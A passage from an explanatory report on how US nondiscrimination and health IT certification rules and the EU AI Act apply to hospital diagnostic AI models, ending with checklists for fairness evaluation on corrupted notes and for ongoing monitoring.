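The central American rule is section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to health programmes that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes almost every hospital. The definition of a "patient care decision support tool" covers any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so a model that predicts diagnoses falls within it. The text in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), current to July 2026, imposes three duties:

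- Hospitals must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect on 1 May 2025. They are poorly suited to the problem of corrupted notes because they depend on what goes into the model. They would cover a system like Koo's, which receives demographic information, if that information includes age or race. If the hospital deleted those fields, it could argue that the two duties no longer applied, although Adam and colleagues found that models can infer race from the remaining text. The general ban would still apply. Section 92.210 contains no numerical limit and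 doesn't define "reasonable efforts", but a hospital that had counted twice as many errors in one group's notes and done nothing would presumably find it hard to claim that it had made reasonable efforts.

Federal rules for certified health record software came closer to requiring a relevant test, but those provisions are about to be removed. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the data behind the tool, its known limits and how well it performs. Developers also had to analyse and manage the tool's risks, including those to robustness and fairness. The regulation did not prescribe a test on damaged input, but such a test would have been an excellent way to examine robustness and fairness together.

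The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed in late 2025 to "fully remove" these "model card" requirements (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule, HTI-5, removes them, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The Government Accountability Office's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that follow on 1 January, so the old requirements have about three weeks left.

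ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency also argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some said the cards' real readers are the hospital teams that choose and oversee software, which seems right. A hospital can't do much to reduce a tool's risk of discrimination without knowing how the developer tested it, and many decision support tools never go through FDA review. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A hospital should add to this list the developer's results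 on damaged notes for each racial group, with the number of cases.

The EU's AI Act will eventually require more. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias and make the systems "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those in the environment where the system operates. An obvious way to meet both duties would be to test on corrupted notes and compare groups, though the Act doesn't specify that. Under the Act, test data should also reflect the setting where the system will be used. Testing only on tidy notes would therefore be a mistake if the hospital's real notes are untidy, even though the Act also requires test data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible".

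These duties do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first group includes the triage of emergency patients, and the second includes AI in medical devices.

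### A checklist for the report

An evaluation that a hospital can act on should contain:

- **Model:** its exact version, the full prompt with every demographic field, the temperature and the dates of the runs.
- **Groups:** who recorded patients' race and how, with the number of patients and of cases in each group for each diagnosis.
- **Correct answers:** where they came from, and what a chart review found about missed diagnoses in each group.
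- **Exposure:** how many of each group's real notes reviewers checked against the source, and the errors they found.
- **Corruption:** the type, the unit of the rate, the rate actually achieved in each group, and how many doses, negations and laboratory values changed.
- **Results:** true and false positive counts for each group on clean and corrupted notes, and how often answers changed when the same clean notes went in twice.
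- **Comparison:** the difference in effects for each comparison planned in advance, with its interval.
- **Patients:** extra missed cases and false alarms, per 10,000 and in the hospital's own numbers.
- **Decision:** the limit, its clinical reason, the date the hospital fixed it, and the outcome.
- **Gaps in the evidence:** every group too small to judge, by name, and what the hospital will do for its patients.

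### A checklist for monitoring

Waiting for a small group's TPR to fall is too slow, so most of the monitoring has to look at things that change sooner:

- Keep a fixed set of clean and corrupted notes from every group, and rerun it whenever the supplier changes the model or the hospital changes the prompt. Because the same patients appear each time, this can reveal a change long before enough new cases arrive.
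- Recount errors in each group's notes every few months, and immediately after installing a new scanner, dictation program or AI scribe.
- Read a random sample of unflagged patients' notes in each group. This takes patience. If 5% of patients have the disease, the TPR is 0.75 and the FPR is 0.10, then 1,000 unflagged charts will contain only about 14 missed cases. Diagnoses that doctors make later can help to find more.
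- Log the alerts that staff override, the answers that reviewers reverse and the time each review takes, and break these down by group.
- Add up small groups' cases over the years and, where possible, across hospitals, instead of testing each month separately.
- Decide before launch which result will suspend the tool, and name the person who has the authority to switch it off.
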